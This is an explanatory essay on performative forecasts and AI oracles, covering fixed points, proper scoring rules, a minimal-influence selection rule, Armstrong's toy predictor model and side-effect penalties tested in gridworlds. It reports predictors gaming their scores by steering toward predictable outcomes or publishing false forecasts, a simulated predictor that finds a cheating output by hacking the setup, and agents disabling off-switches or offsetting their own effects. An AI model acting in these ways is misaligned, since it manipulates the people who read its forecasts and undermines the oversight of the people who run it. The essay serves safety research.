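# Minimal-Influence Forecasts as an Impact Measure for Predictors

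## Why can more than one forecast be accurate?

A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the probability of what it forecasts. Economic outlooks, election polls and traffic reports are all performative to some degree, because people act on them. As a result, several forecasts of the same event may each be accurate if published. One proposal for choosing among them, the minimal-influence rule, is to publish the accurate forecast that moves outcomes least from a baseline, such as what would have happened if nobody had published a forecast.

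Bank runs are the textbook case. A bank keeps only part of its deposits in cash, so it fails if enough customers withdraw at once. If a trusted newspaper announces that a run is unlikely, customers leave their money in the bank, but if it announces that a run is coming, they withdraw it. Share prices can work the same way. On the AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Rubi and Johannes describe a highly trusted oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. If it predicts that a price will rise, people buy and the price rises; if it predicts a fall, they sell and the price falls. A forecast can also make itself false. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), gives the example of a traffic service that sends drivers onto a road by predicting that it will be empty.

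The response map R takes the published probability p of an event to R(p), the event's probability once people have read p. (With more than two possible outcomes, p and R(p) are probability distributions.) A forecast p is self-consistent, or a fixed point of R, when R(p) = p, which means that it is still accurate after people have reacted to it.

### Does an accurate public forecast exist?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting could not meet this condition, because any forecast published with authority would set off economic activity that would change the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) answered this in *The Predictability of Social Events* by separating private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones. They showed that a public prediction can still come true if R is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast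 never makes the outcome jump. Herbert Simon took up the same problem for election forecasts that year.

For a single probability, the proof can be shown on a graph of R, with the published forecast p on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability R(p) on the vertical axis. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the curve starts at or above the diagonal where the two are equal and ends at or below it. A continuous curve must therefore meet the diagonal at some point, where R(p) = p. This is the intermediate value theorem applied to R(p) − p, which is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to any finite number of outcomes.

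The argument can fail if the curve is not continuous. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylized Covid-19 example. Policymakers impose social distancing only if the forecast chance of many cases exceeds 50 percent, and distancing always works. Many cases therefore follow any forecast up to 50 percent, and few cases follow any higher forecast. The curve drops from the top of the square to the bottom without meeting the diagonal, so no forecast is accurate.

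Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know all of R, including how far the public will believe the announcement, and that each degree of belief produces a different correct prediction.

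*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) drops the continuity condition by letting the forecaster randomize and by asking for accuracy on average, across a chosen collection of statistical tests. Under that standard, an algorithm can always find valid predictions efficiently from data, however abruptly people respond. But the standard can be weak. In the distancing example, a forecaster could toss a coin to choose between publishing 50 percent and publishing slightly more. There would be many cases half the time, so the forecasts would be right on average, but each one would miss the true probability by about 50 points. Perdomo's examples also show that predictions can pass every such test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

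### Three crossings

The pencil has to touch the diagonal at least once, but it may do so more often. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a bank run with this response map:

R(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The curve starts at about 8 percent on the left edge, just above the diagonal. It crosses below the diagonal at 10 percent, back above it at 60 percent, and below it again at 90 percent, ending slightly under the top corner. A newspaper with this readership could announce a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a run and be exactly right in each case.

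Whether more than one forecast can be accurate depends on how strongly people follow the forecast. A smooth curve can meet the diagonal more than once only if, somewhere along it, raising the forecast by one point raises the actual probability by at least one point. If the response is weaker than that everywhere, there is only one fixed point. A continuous curve that slopes downward throughout, as in the traffic case, also has only one. Palacio-Vera similarly sorts people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. His examples are bank runs for trackers and traffic jams for hermits.

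The three crossings differ in what happens if the newspaper keeps revising its forecast to match the resulting chance of a run. If it first publishes 50 percent, the chance becomes 47.6 percent. Publishing 47.6 percent changes the chance to 44.6 percent, and further revisions bring the forecast down to 10 percent. A first forecast of 70 percent leads instead to 71.8, then 73.8, and eventually 90 percent. The crossings at 10 and 90 percent are stable, because revisions move nearby forecasts toward them. The crossing at 60 percent is unstable. Publishing exactly 60 percent would be accurate, but after even the smallest error, revisions move the forecast away from it. A crossing is stable if the slope of the curve there is between −1 and 1. The slopes at 10, 60 and 90 percent are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64.

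The basin of a fixed point is the set of starting forecasts from which revision leads to it. In this example, starting forecasts below 60 percent are in the basin of 10 percent, and those above 60 percent are in the basin of 90 percent.

Machine learning has its own version of this process. Developers retrain a deployed model on fresh data, the new model changes behavior, and the next round of data reflects the change. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out conditions under which such retraining converges to a single point. For one probability and squared error, the main condition comes down to a response slope below 1 in size everywhere. The bank map breaks it around the middle, so where retraining ends depends on where it began. (In this literature "performatively stable" describes a model that is optimal for the data it brings about. For probability forecasts that covers every fixed point, including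 the one at 60 percent.)

### What a score rewards

The difference between 10 and 90 percent matters greatly to the bank's customers, but checking the forecast against the outcome cannot favor either number. Whoever picks the number also helps decide whether the bank survives. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) emphasizes that people consult a forecaster in order to act on the answer, so influence is not a defect in itself. The problem is that a predictor with several self-fulfilling answers available could choose whichever one suits its own objective.

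A natural objective for a forecaster is to do well under a scoring rule, which grades each forecast against the outcome. The rule is proper if, for events that the forecast cannot affect, reporting one's true belief gives the highest expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The usual example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. When the true probability is q, a forecast of p has an expected penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². An accurate forecast has p = q, so its expected penalty is q(1 − q), which is largest when q is 50 percent and zero when q is 0 or 1.

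So even a predictor that restricts itself to accurate forecasts has a reason to prefer the outcome that is easiest to predict. In the bank example, the Brier penalty is 0.24 for the 60 percent forecast and 0.09 for both the 10 and 90 percent forecasts. The score therefore gives the predictor no reason to prefer a bank that will probably survive over one that will probably fail. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, a fixed point between two others never scores best. Rubi and Johannes conclude that this is worrying for powerful AI systems, because human life is fairly chaotic and the most predictable worlds may be very bad for people.

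The incentive can also pull a predictor away from accuracy altogether. The figures below apply the Brier score to the same bank.

| Published chance of a run | Chance that follows | Accurate? | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | no | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | yes | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | yes | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | yes | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | no | 0.054 |

The forecaster does best by reporting that the run is certain to happen. This report is wrong by 5.4 points, but it makes the outcome so much more predictable that the forecaster still scores better.

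The optimal report can be inaccurate even when there is only one accurate forecast, or fixed point. Suppose an event's only accurate forecast is 60 percent, and each one-point increase in the forecast raises the true probability by 0.4 points. The report with the best expected Brier score is 80 percent, which gives the event a 68 percent chance. Let the response map R(p) be the true probability after a report of p. At any Brier-optimal report strictly between 0 and 1, the error p − R(p) equals the slope of R multiplied by p − 0.5, so the error is zero only if the forecast has no marginal influence at that point or is exactly 50 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are response maps with a single fixed point that is not the best report. They also prove that, under mild assumptions about how response maps vary, an optimal report in the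 interior is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly drawn linear maps, the average distance between the optimal report and the true distribution was 0.10.

For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct exponential scoring rules that bring the best report as close to accuracy as one likes, provided one knows a limit on how steep R can be. Under these rules, the penalty for the same error differs enormously across the range, and may be vastly larger near two thirds than near one half. They show that any rule achieving this accuracy has the same flaw. With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can achieve it. Even with the two-outcome rules, the forecaster still prefers either the highest or the lowest of the available fixed points.

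Another option is to change what the predictor optimizes. Training can hold the outcome distribution fixed while adjusting the forecast to match it, then repeat with the distribution that results. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a companion post to the 2023 paper, recommends this over directly maximizing the score because the predictor reports its true beliefs and does not optimize its choice of fixed point. The starting forecast and the details of the procedure still determine which fixed point it reaches.

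Boeken and colleagues later proved a broader impossibility result for classical scoring rules and proposed two further remedies. The first is to use conditional forecasts. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster states the chance of many cases with distancing and the chance without it, and both statements stay correct whatever the policymakers decide. If the conditions cover every way the forecast can affect the outcome, there is also only one correct forecast. Classical scores can still create bad incentives for conditional forecasts, but in certain decision problems a suitable score can reward both correct forecasts and good decisions. The second remedy is to score the forecaster on an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the distribution it brings about. This rewards accuracy, but the gap is zero at every fixed point, so forecasts of 10 and 90 percent still have the same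 expected score.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead has several predictors compete in a zero-sum contest over forecasts conditional on a decision. Two papers from 2026 address the choice among self-fulfilling forecasts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* assigns this choice to a component outside the predictor that applies explicit, audited criteria. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles* develops an answer that treats all the self-fulfilling values even-handedly.

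### The economists' fundamental solution

Economists found the same multiplicity in models with rational expectations, where people's forecasts of prices match the prices the model produces. Many of these models have a whole family of price paths that satisfy every equation. McCallum (1999), in *Roles of the Minimal State Variable Criterion in Rational Expectations Models*, defends choosing the solution that uses the smallest set of variables needed to determine the price. In his simplest example, the money supply grows at a constant rate, and last period's inflation doesn't appear in the equations. One solution also leaves it out. In the others, past inflation affects present inflation, but only because everybody expects it to. McCallum calls the first the fundamentals solution and treats the others as containing bubbles or sunspots. Economists use "sunspots" to mean irrelevant events that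 move prices because people believe they will. Desgranges and Gauthier (2003) note that the criterion also applies where the more common test, dynamic stability, leaves several possible solutions.

We can't call one of the bank forecasts fundamental in this sense and dismiss the others as bubbles. The forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent solve the same equation in the same variable, so none of them has a superfluous variable to remove. The published forecast belongs in the equation because it is one of the causes of the outcome. Removing it leaves a private prediction, which may become false when published.

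McCallum rejects a rival criterion, which selects the path with the least variance, partly because no individual in the economy has an incentive to bring that path about. But a single influential predictor rewarded for accuracy may have both the incentive and the means to do so.

A refinement that McCallum proposed elsewhere comes closer by requiring a solution to change continuously as the influence of expectations shrinks to zero. For the bank, this would mean imagining customers who respond less and less to the newspaper, until the chance of a run is what it would have been with no forecast. The response map R describes only what follows each published forecast, so someone has to supply this no-forecast probability separately. The minimal-influence rule also needs it as its baseline.

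## What exactly is the forecast with the least influence?

The minimal-influence rule takes three inputs: the response map R, a baseline B and a distance D. B is the outcome distribution that would follow if nobody published a forecast, although one could choose a different baseline. D(q, B) measures how far an outcome distribution q is from B, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Among all forecasts p with R(p) = p, the rule selects the one that minimizes

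D(R(p), B)

This quantity is the forecast's influence, and the forecast that minimizes it is the fundamental forecast.

Suppose the bank would face a 30 percent chance of a run if the newspaper printed nothing, and let D be the difference in percentage points. The three accurate forecasts, 10, 60 and 90 percent, would move the chance of a run by 20, 30 and 60 points, so the fundamental forecast is 10 percent. The rule selects 10 percent for any baseline below 35 percent, 60 percent for baselines between 35 and 75 percent, and 90 percent for baselines above 75 percent. The rule does not depend on whether a fixed point is stable, so it can select the unstable one at 60 percent.

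R has to describe the effect of publishing a forecast, not what the forecast reveals. Newspapers mostly print alarming forecasts about banks that are already in trouble, so the share of past alarms that ended in a run overstates their effect. Boeken and colleagues avoid this confusion by defining a correct forecast through an intervention. R(p) is the outcome distribution that would follow if someone set the forecast to p from outside, whatever the reasons for choosing it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses the same method.

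No published source appears to state the rule under this name. The closest relative is an option that Jobst Heitzig considers and rejects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, which is to report the whole range from the baseline to the nearest stable fixed point. He objects that announcing such a range may push people toward a different equilibrium. This does not apply to a single fixed point, which comes true when published. His objection that the selection jumps when the baseline crosses the midpoint between two fixed points does apply. For the bank, this happens at 35 percent, although nothing about the customers' behavior changes there. Heitzig also objects that choosing the nearest point optimizes an outside objective, which is the kind of discretion he wants to remove. Fixing B and D in advance does not remove that discretion, but gives it to the designers instead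 of the predictor.

### Existence and ties

If R and D are both continuous, a fundamental forecast always exists. The fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one candidate. Because the set of candidates contains its boundary points, one candidate is at least as close to the baseline as all the others.

If R jumps, there may be accurate forecasts but none that is closest to the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 20 percent, every forecast above 30 percent is accurate, and any forecast of 30 percent or less makes the event certain. Then 31 percent is closer to the baseline than 32, 30.1 is closer than 31, and so on without end. Restricting forecasts to whole percentages solves this, and the rule then selects 31 percent.

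The fundamental forecast has zero influence exactly when the baseline is a fixed point. In the extreme case where the public makes every forecast come true, so that R(p) = p for all p, the rule selects the baseline B, and publication changes nothing. When the baseline is not a fixed point, every accurate forecast moves the outcome, and the rule can only limit how far.

Two or more fixed points may be equally far from the baseline. For a single probability, at most two can tie, one on each side of the baseline, but with more outcomes many can. A slight change in the baseline usually breaks a tie, so near a tie, a small error in estimating the baseline can change the forecast a lot. In the bank example, raising the baseline from 34 to 36 percent raises the forecast from 10 to 60 percent.

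The designers need to fix a tie-break in advance, because otherwise the predictor regains the choice that the rule was meant to take away. Bengio and colleagues suggest one criterion for choosing among self-consistent forecasts, which is to prefer the one with the lower predicted probability of harm. For the bank, this would be the forecast of 10 percent.

### When no forecast is accurate

If there is no fixed point, the rule has nothing to select. One possible fix is to set a tolerance ε, admit every forecast whose error |p − R(p)| is at most ε, and minimize influence among those. But the tolerance also changes the answer when accurate forecasts do exist, because the predictor can use the permitted error to reduce its influence. For the bank with a 30 percent baseline and a tolerance of two points, the best choice is to publish about 13.8 percent while expecting 11.8. This lowers the influence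 from 20 points to 18.2, but the predictor knows that the published forecast is wrong. A tolerance therefore makes sense only after the search for an exact fixed point has failed.

Bengio and colleagues propose a fallback that doesn't use a tolerance, which is to publish a forecast that approximately minimizes the error. How good this is depends on the size of the smallest possible error. In the social distancing example, that error is 50 points. It occurs when the published forecast is 50 percent, because many cases are then certain.

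*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) studies another option, in which an institution draws at random from several predictive models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a noticeably lower loss on the data the mixture produces. Stable mixtures exist no matter how abruptly people respond, and the paper's algorithm finds one with exponentially fewer trial deployments than an earlier method.

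One could extend the minimal-influence rule to mixtures, but averaging can conceal influence. Suppose that without a forecast, policymakers would impose distancing half the time. The coin toss between publishing 50 percent and slightly more also leads to many cases half the time, so the average outcome equals the baseline even though each published forecast fully determines what happens. It would be better to calculate each forecast's influence separately and then average the results, which gives 50 points here.

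Conditional forecasts avoid the problem if the conditions cover every route by which the forecast can affect the outcome, because there is then no choice left to make. Boeken and colleagues also prove that no weaker conditions guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists if the forecaster knows which variables affect which, but not how. Such a forecast still has influence, because it can persuade policymakers to impose distancing.

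### Why the predictor needs a duty to answer

If influence is measured against the world without a forecast, silence has none by definition. A predictor that could choose silence would therefore never need to publish, since a forecast can at best match silence. The rule of choosing the forecast with the least influence only makes sense once someone else has decided that there will be a forecast.

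Bengio and colleagues separate these two decisions. Software around the predictor finds a self-consistent forecast, and a guardrail then decides whether to release it. The designers name a harmful event in advance, and the guardrail compares the event's predicted log-odds with and without publication of the forecast. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the event happens and the probability that it does not. The guardrail withholds the forecast if publication would raise the log-odds by a set threshold or more. Like the minimal-influence rule, it uses publishing no forecast as the baseline. But it counts only increases in the log-odds of one harmful event, and it may release any forecast that raises them by less than the threshold.

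The two tests can disagree. Suppose the harmful event is a run on the bank and the baseline is 80 percent, so the fundamental forecast is 90 percent. Publishing 90 percent raises the log-odds of a run by about 0.81, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would block it. The guardrail would allow the accurate forecasts of 10 and 60 percent, which make a run less likely. But if it blocks the 90 percent forecast and publishes nothing instead, the chance of a run is 80 percent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes withholding an answer is the cautious option, and they say that cases where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis.

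### The rule at a fixed point

The rule becomes much simpler if D looks only at the quantity being forecast. Every candidate is a fixed point, so R(p) = p, and we can replace R(p) with p in the formula for influence:

D(R(p), B) = D(p, B)

R still determines which forecasts are candidates, but the comparison between them now depends only on how far each forecast is from the baseline.

A counterfactual predictor forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so an accurate one gives the baseline, B, as its answer. The minimal-influence rule therefore selects the self-consistent forecast closest to that answer. In Grunberg and Modigliani's terms, this is the correct public prediction that differs least from the correct private one.

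The baseline is necessary because we can't infer a predictor's influence from its accuracy alone. Perdomo points out that when a predictor passes every statistical test on the outcomes it brings about, those outcomes look as if they were drawn from its forecasts. Someone who saw only the record might conclude that the predictor was just very good at predicting and had no effect on events.

The simplified formula leaves out effects on anything other than the forecast quantity. Suppose a forecast of a company's share price leads its managers to close a factory. If the price ends up close to the baseline, the measured influence is small, no matter how many people lose their jobs. Measuring D over more variables could include these effects, but the forecast does not state what will happen to those variables, so someone would have to predict each candidate's effects on them separately.

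Heitzig objects to publishing the counterfactual answer itself because anyone who reads it knows that its premise, that nobody will read it, is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer may not match what actually happens. The minimal-influence rule meets this objection by requiring self-consistency and using the counterfactual answer only as a reference point.

### Armstrong's toy model

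The counterfactual predictor comes from *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017), which proposes two designs meant to get useful answers from a powerful AI system without giving it a reason to manipulate its users. The counterfactual design sometimes erases the answer before anyone reads it and rewards the system only for its accuracy on those occasions. The low-bandwidth design restricts the system to a short list of possible answers. In 2019, Armstrong compared simplified versions of both with two less careful designs in a toy model.

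In this model, the predictor publishes a number x between −5 and 5 and then observes an outcome y. The outcome is normally distributed, and its mean f(x) depends on the forecast:

- f(x) = 2x + 2 for x up to −1
- f(x) = x + 1 for x between −1 and 1
- f(x) = −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 for x above 1

The noise g(x), the standard deviation of the outcome, also depends on the forecast x. It is 0 when x ≤ −2.5, 1 when −2.5 < x ≤ 1, and x when x > 1. The predictor's loss is the squared difference between x and y, which averages (x − f(x))² + g(x)².

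A forecast is self-consistent here if it equals the mean outcome, so that f(x) = x. On the first piece, 2x + 2 = x gives x = −2. The second piece has no solution, because x + 1 never equals x. The third piece gives 3x² − 13x + 4 = 0, which has the solutions 4 and 1/3, but only 4 lies above 1. The slope of f is 2 at −2 and −5/6 at 4, so the fixed point at 4 is stable and the one at −2 is unstable.

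Armstrong adds an exception in a tiny region around 2.5, where a forecast represents cheating by hacking the setup or tricking the reader. Such a forecast matches the outcome perfectly, with no noise.

He ran three of the designs as follows, with 1,000 runs each for the naive and low-bandwidth predictors:

- **Naive predictor.** It ignores its own effect on the outcome. It starts with a random forecast and then always publishes the average of all outcomes so far, for 10,000 steps. In 69.3 percent of runs it converged to 4. In the other 30.7 percent it got stuck at −5, the lowest forecast allowed. These shares are close to what the starting points would suggest, since 30 percent of the range lies below the unstable fixed point at −2.
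- **Low-bandwidth predictor.** It may publish only the 11 whole numbers from −5 to 5. It tries them out for 1,000 turns and then keeps publishing the one with the lowest average loss. It settled on −2 in 50.3 percent of runs and on −3 in 49.7 percent. Both have an expected loss of 1: at −2 the loss is all noise, while at −3 there is no noise but the mean outcome is −4.
- **High-bandwidth predictor.** It works in the same way but can choose among 101 values, spaced 0.1 apart. It found the cheating output at 2.5 and from then on published nothing else.

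The fourth design is the counterfactual predictor. On each turn, the system has a one-in-ten chance of erasing the forecast and sending out a default value of 0 instead. The predictor learns only from those turns. Since f(0) = 1 and g(0) = 1, the outcomes it learns from have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and its forecast quickly settles at 1. Training does not push it toward 2.5, because an erased forecast cannot affect the outcome.

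In this model, the baseline differs slightly from silence because people still receive a number, the default value. The comparison of designs below uses the outcome after a forecast of 0 as the baseline.

| Design | Forecast | Mean outcome | Error | Distance of mean from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, 69.3% of runs | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Naive, 30.7% of runs | −5 | −8 | 3 | 9 |
| Low-bandwidth, 50.3% of runs | −2 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
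| Low-bandwidth, 49.7% of runs | −3 | −4 | 1 | 5 |
| High-bandwidth | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The counterfactual predictor's forecast of 1 is correct for the one turn in ten when nobody reads it. On the other nine, people read the forecast and the mean outcome is f(1) = 2.

The minimal-influence rule would select the cheating output, whose distance is only 1.5. If that output is excluded, −2 and 4 tie, because each moves the mean by 3. Two reasonable ways of breaking the tie give opposite answers. A distance that also accounts for the spread of outcomes would favor −2, where the standard deviation is 1, as in the baseline, over 4, where the standard deviation is 4. But if the predictor starts from the default and keeps revising its forecast to match the mean outcome, the forecasts go from 0 to 1, 2, 3.67 and 4.22, and eventually settle at 4.

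### Constraint or penalty?

The minimal-influence rule treats accuracy as a constraint, so no reduction in influence can justify a false forecast. A more familiar approach in machine learning is to add the two goals together and let a weight k decide how much influence matters. In Armstrong's model, such a predictor would minimize

(x − f(x))² + k(f(x) − 1)²

The first term is the squared error of the forecast, and the second is the squared distance between the mean outcome and the baseline mean of 1. We can find the minimum by checking each of the three pieces of f, again leaving out the cheating output.

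- For x between −1 and 1, the error is always 1 and the mean is x away from the baseline. The total is 1 + kx², which is lowest at x = 0, where it equals 1.
- For x below −1, the total is (x + 2)² + k(2x + 1)². Setting the derivative to zero gives x = −(2 + 2k)/(1 + 4k), where the total is 9k/(1 + 4k). This is below 1 only if k is less than 1/5. (Once k exceeds 1/2, this solution is no longer below −1, and the total on this piece is always more than 1.)
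- For x above 1, the error is less than 1 only for forecasts between 3.33 and about 4.48. The mean outcome there is at least 3.48, so the second term is at least 6.1k. With k at 1/5 or more, the total is therefore above 1. With a smaller k, the best forecast on this piece still does worse than the best one below −1.

So for any k above 1/5, the predictor does best to publish 0 while expecting 1. This forecast is false, but the world ends up exactly as it would have under the default. Including the noise in the loss does not change this threshold.

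A smaller weight does not make the predictor honest either. With k = 0.1, it publishes −1.57 when the expected outcome is −1.14. A small move away from a fixed point creates an error, but the penalty grows with the square of the error and is negligible at first, while the reduction in influence is proportional to the move. So for any positive weight, some dishonesty improves the predictor's score, unless the forecast has no marginal effect at that point or the outcome already matches the baseline. The penalized forecast approaches a fixed point only as k shrinks toward zero. In Armstrong's model this fixed point is −2, because a small error there reduces influence more than it does at 4.

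What the penalty measures also matters. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies an expert who receives a score for each forecast, minus an expected audit penalty that grows with the forecast's distance from the baseline, the uninfluenced probability. In one of Chan's models, publication moves the probability part of the way from the baseline to the forecast. The baseline is then an accurate forecast, but with a strictly proper score, no audit penalty is large enough to make it the best report, except in special cases such as a baseline of 50 percent. Suppose the baseline is 80 percent, publication moves the probability halfway to the forecast, and the expected penalty is c times the squared distance. Under the Brier score, the best report is 95 percent when c = 1 and 81.5 percent when c = 10.

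Chan solves this by paying the expert a constant amount, so that only the audit cost depends on the forecast. The expert then reports the baseline, just as a counterfactual predictor would. But reporting the baseline can influence the outcome more than an accurate forecast would. In Chan's second model, confident forecasts pull the probability toward 50 percent, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win don't bother to vote. If the baseline is 90 percent, publishing 90 percent lowers the candidate's chance to 64.4 percent, a change of 25.6 points. The only accurate forecast is 77.7 percent, which lowers the chance by 12.3 points. Distance from the baseline reliably measures influence only when the forecast is accurate.

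In Armstrong's model, by contrast, requiring accuracy greatly increases the forecast's influence. Both accurate forecasts move the mean by 3, the counterfactual answer moves it by 1, and the penalized forecast does not move it at all. Someone who cares only about minimizing influence would choose the penalized forecast. But it works only as long as readers take it at face value. If they learn that the predictor publishes 0 when it expects 1, they may start to read 0 as 1, and the mean outcome would then be 2. Readers have no such reason to correct an accurate forecast.

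## What does the rule borrow from side-effect penalties, and what is its baseline?

The penalized predictor in Armstrong's model pays for influence as well as for error. Researchers developed this kind of objective for AI agents that act in the world, such as robots, because a reward for one task leaves out everything else that people care about. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe an agent that has to cross a room quickly when a vase stands on the shortest path. If its reward depends only on speed, the agent walks into the vase and breaks it. Designers could add a rule about vases, but they cannot list everything an agent might break. A side-effect penalty instead charges the agent for changing the world at all, so that its total reward becomes

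r − β · d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and the weight β sets how heavily deviation is penalized. With a well-chosen β, going around the vase lowers the agent's score less than breaking it. An agent whose task is to make an omelette still breaks the eggs, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

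The minimal-influence rule borrows its deviation measure, D, and its baseline, B, from side-effect penalties. Experiments with simple agents show that a badly chosen baseline can cause a lot of trouble.

### Reachability and attainable utility

An early way to measure deviation was by how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline state. This treats all irreversible changes alike, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare all the states that the agent could still reach. Let Reach(s, x) be γ^N, where N is the number of steps on the fastest route from s to x, and γ is a discount factor equal to 1 or slightly less. If there is no route, Reach is 0. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states x:

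d(s, s′) = average over x of max(Reach(s′, x) − Reach(s, x), 0)

In a world of ten states, with γ = 1, an action that made six of them unreachable would receive a penalty of 0.6, and one that made two unreachable would receive a penalty of 0.2. Gains in reachability do not affect the penalty.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, each of which stands for a goal that someone might later give the agent. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward of type i that the agent could collect, with later rewards discounted, if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i. The penalty compares action a with doing nothing, written ∅:

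Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximizes

r(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where λ does the work of β. Scale(s) is the sum of all the Q_i(s, ∅), and dividing by it removes the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards. Damage to factory equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, so it costs the agent a lot even if none of the auxiliary goals concerns that equipment. Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary goals at random and found that five were enough to prevent side effects in their tests.

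AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

### What the gridworld tests separated

Both teams tested their penalties in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. They compared three baselines:

- the **starting state**, in which the agent found the world
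- **inaction from the start**, the state the world would be in by now if the agent had never done anything
- **stepwise inaction**, the state that would follow if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' boards, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. When the baseline was the starting state, an eaten dish counted as a deviation, so agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the sushi off the belt. Preventing changes that the agent did not cause is called interference. These agents scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behavior, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Both inaction baselines stopped the interference, because the customer also eats the sushi when the agent does nothing.

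On another board, a vase travels toward the end of a belt, where it will break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent keeps being penalized while the vase is intact. Agents with a discounted relative reachability penalty took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back. Undoing one's own useful effects to return to the baseline is called offsetting. A stepwise inaction baseline prevents it, because once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe.

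Turner and colleagues compared variants of AUP with relative reachability on five boards. Every penalty passed two of them, which tested whether the agent would push a crate into a corner or bump into a person. The other three separated the designs:

| Penalty | Baseline | Leaves off-switch alone | Does not offset | Does not interfere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | stepwise inaction | yes | yes | yes |
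| AUP | inaction from the start | yes | no | yes |
| AUP | starting state | no | yes | no |
| AUP, losses only | stepwise inaction | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | inaction from the start | no | no | yes |
| None | none | no | yes | yes |

Relative reachability failed twice here, but the AUP variants suggest that measuring reachability was not the cause. AUP also failed the offsetting test when its baseline was inaction from the start, and it failed the off-switch test when it counted only losses. Turner and colleagues therefore expected relative reachability to pass all five boards if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues later found that relative reachability did as well as attainable utility on their sushi, vase and box boards when both used stepwise inaction, but they did not run the off-switch test with that baseline.

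These tests favored the penalties. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight β for each penalty on each board and kept the one that performed best by the designers' true preferences, which a real designer could not measure so easily. They also gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. So the failures come from the designs rather than a poor choice of weight, but the successes depend on knowing the baseline exactly, and a forecaster has to estimate it.

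### From gridworlds to language models

Most of this work dates from 2017 to 2021, but researchers have since adapted the penalties to language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of AUP but replaces the Q-values with scores from several weaker models that act as overseers. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between its scores and those of a baseline action. The weight λ, no longer fixed, rises after a harmful action and falls after a harmless one, by amounts that keep the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target.

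Overman and Bayati tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with human-labeled ethical violations such as deception and theft. In one game, an agent without a penalty committed violations at a rate of 21.5 percent and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 15 percent, the rate was 12.7 percent and the reward 55.5. With a target of 5 percent, the rate fell to 6.2 percent and the reward to 39.5. The games don't let the agent do nothing, so the baseline was the available action with the fewest violations. The penalty therefore measures distance from good conduct, unlike the gridworld penalties, which used what would have happened anyway as the baseline.

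Other recent work keeps only parts of the older designs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalizes only harmful changes, the choice that failed Turner and colleagues' off-switch test. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five objectives, including a version of AUP, in strict order of priority, so no single weight has to balance them.

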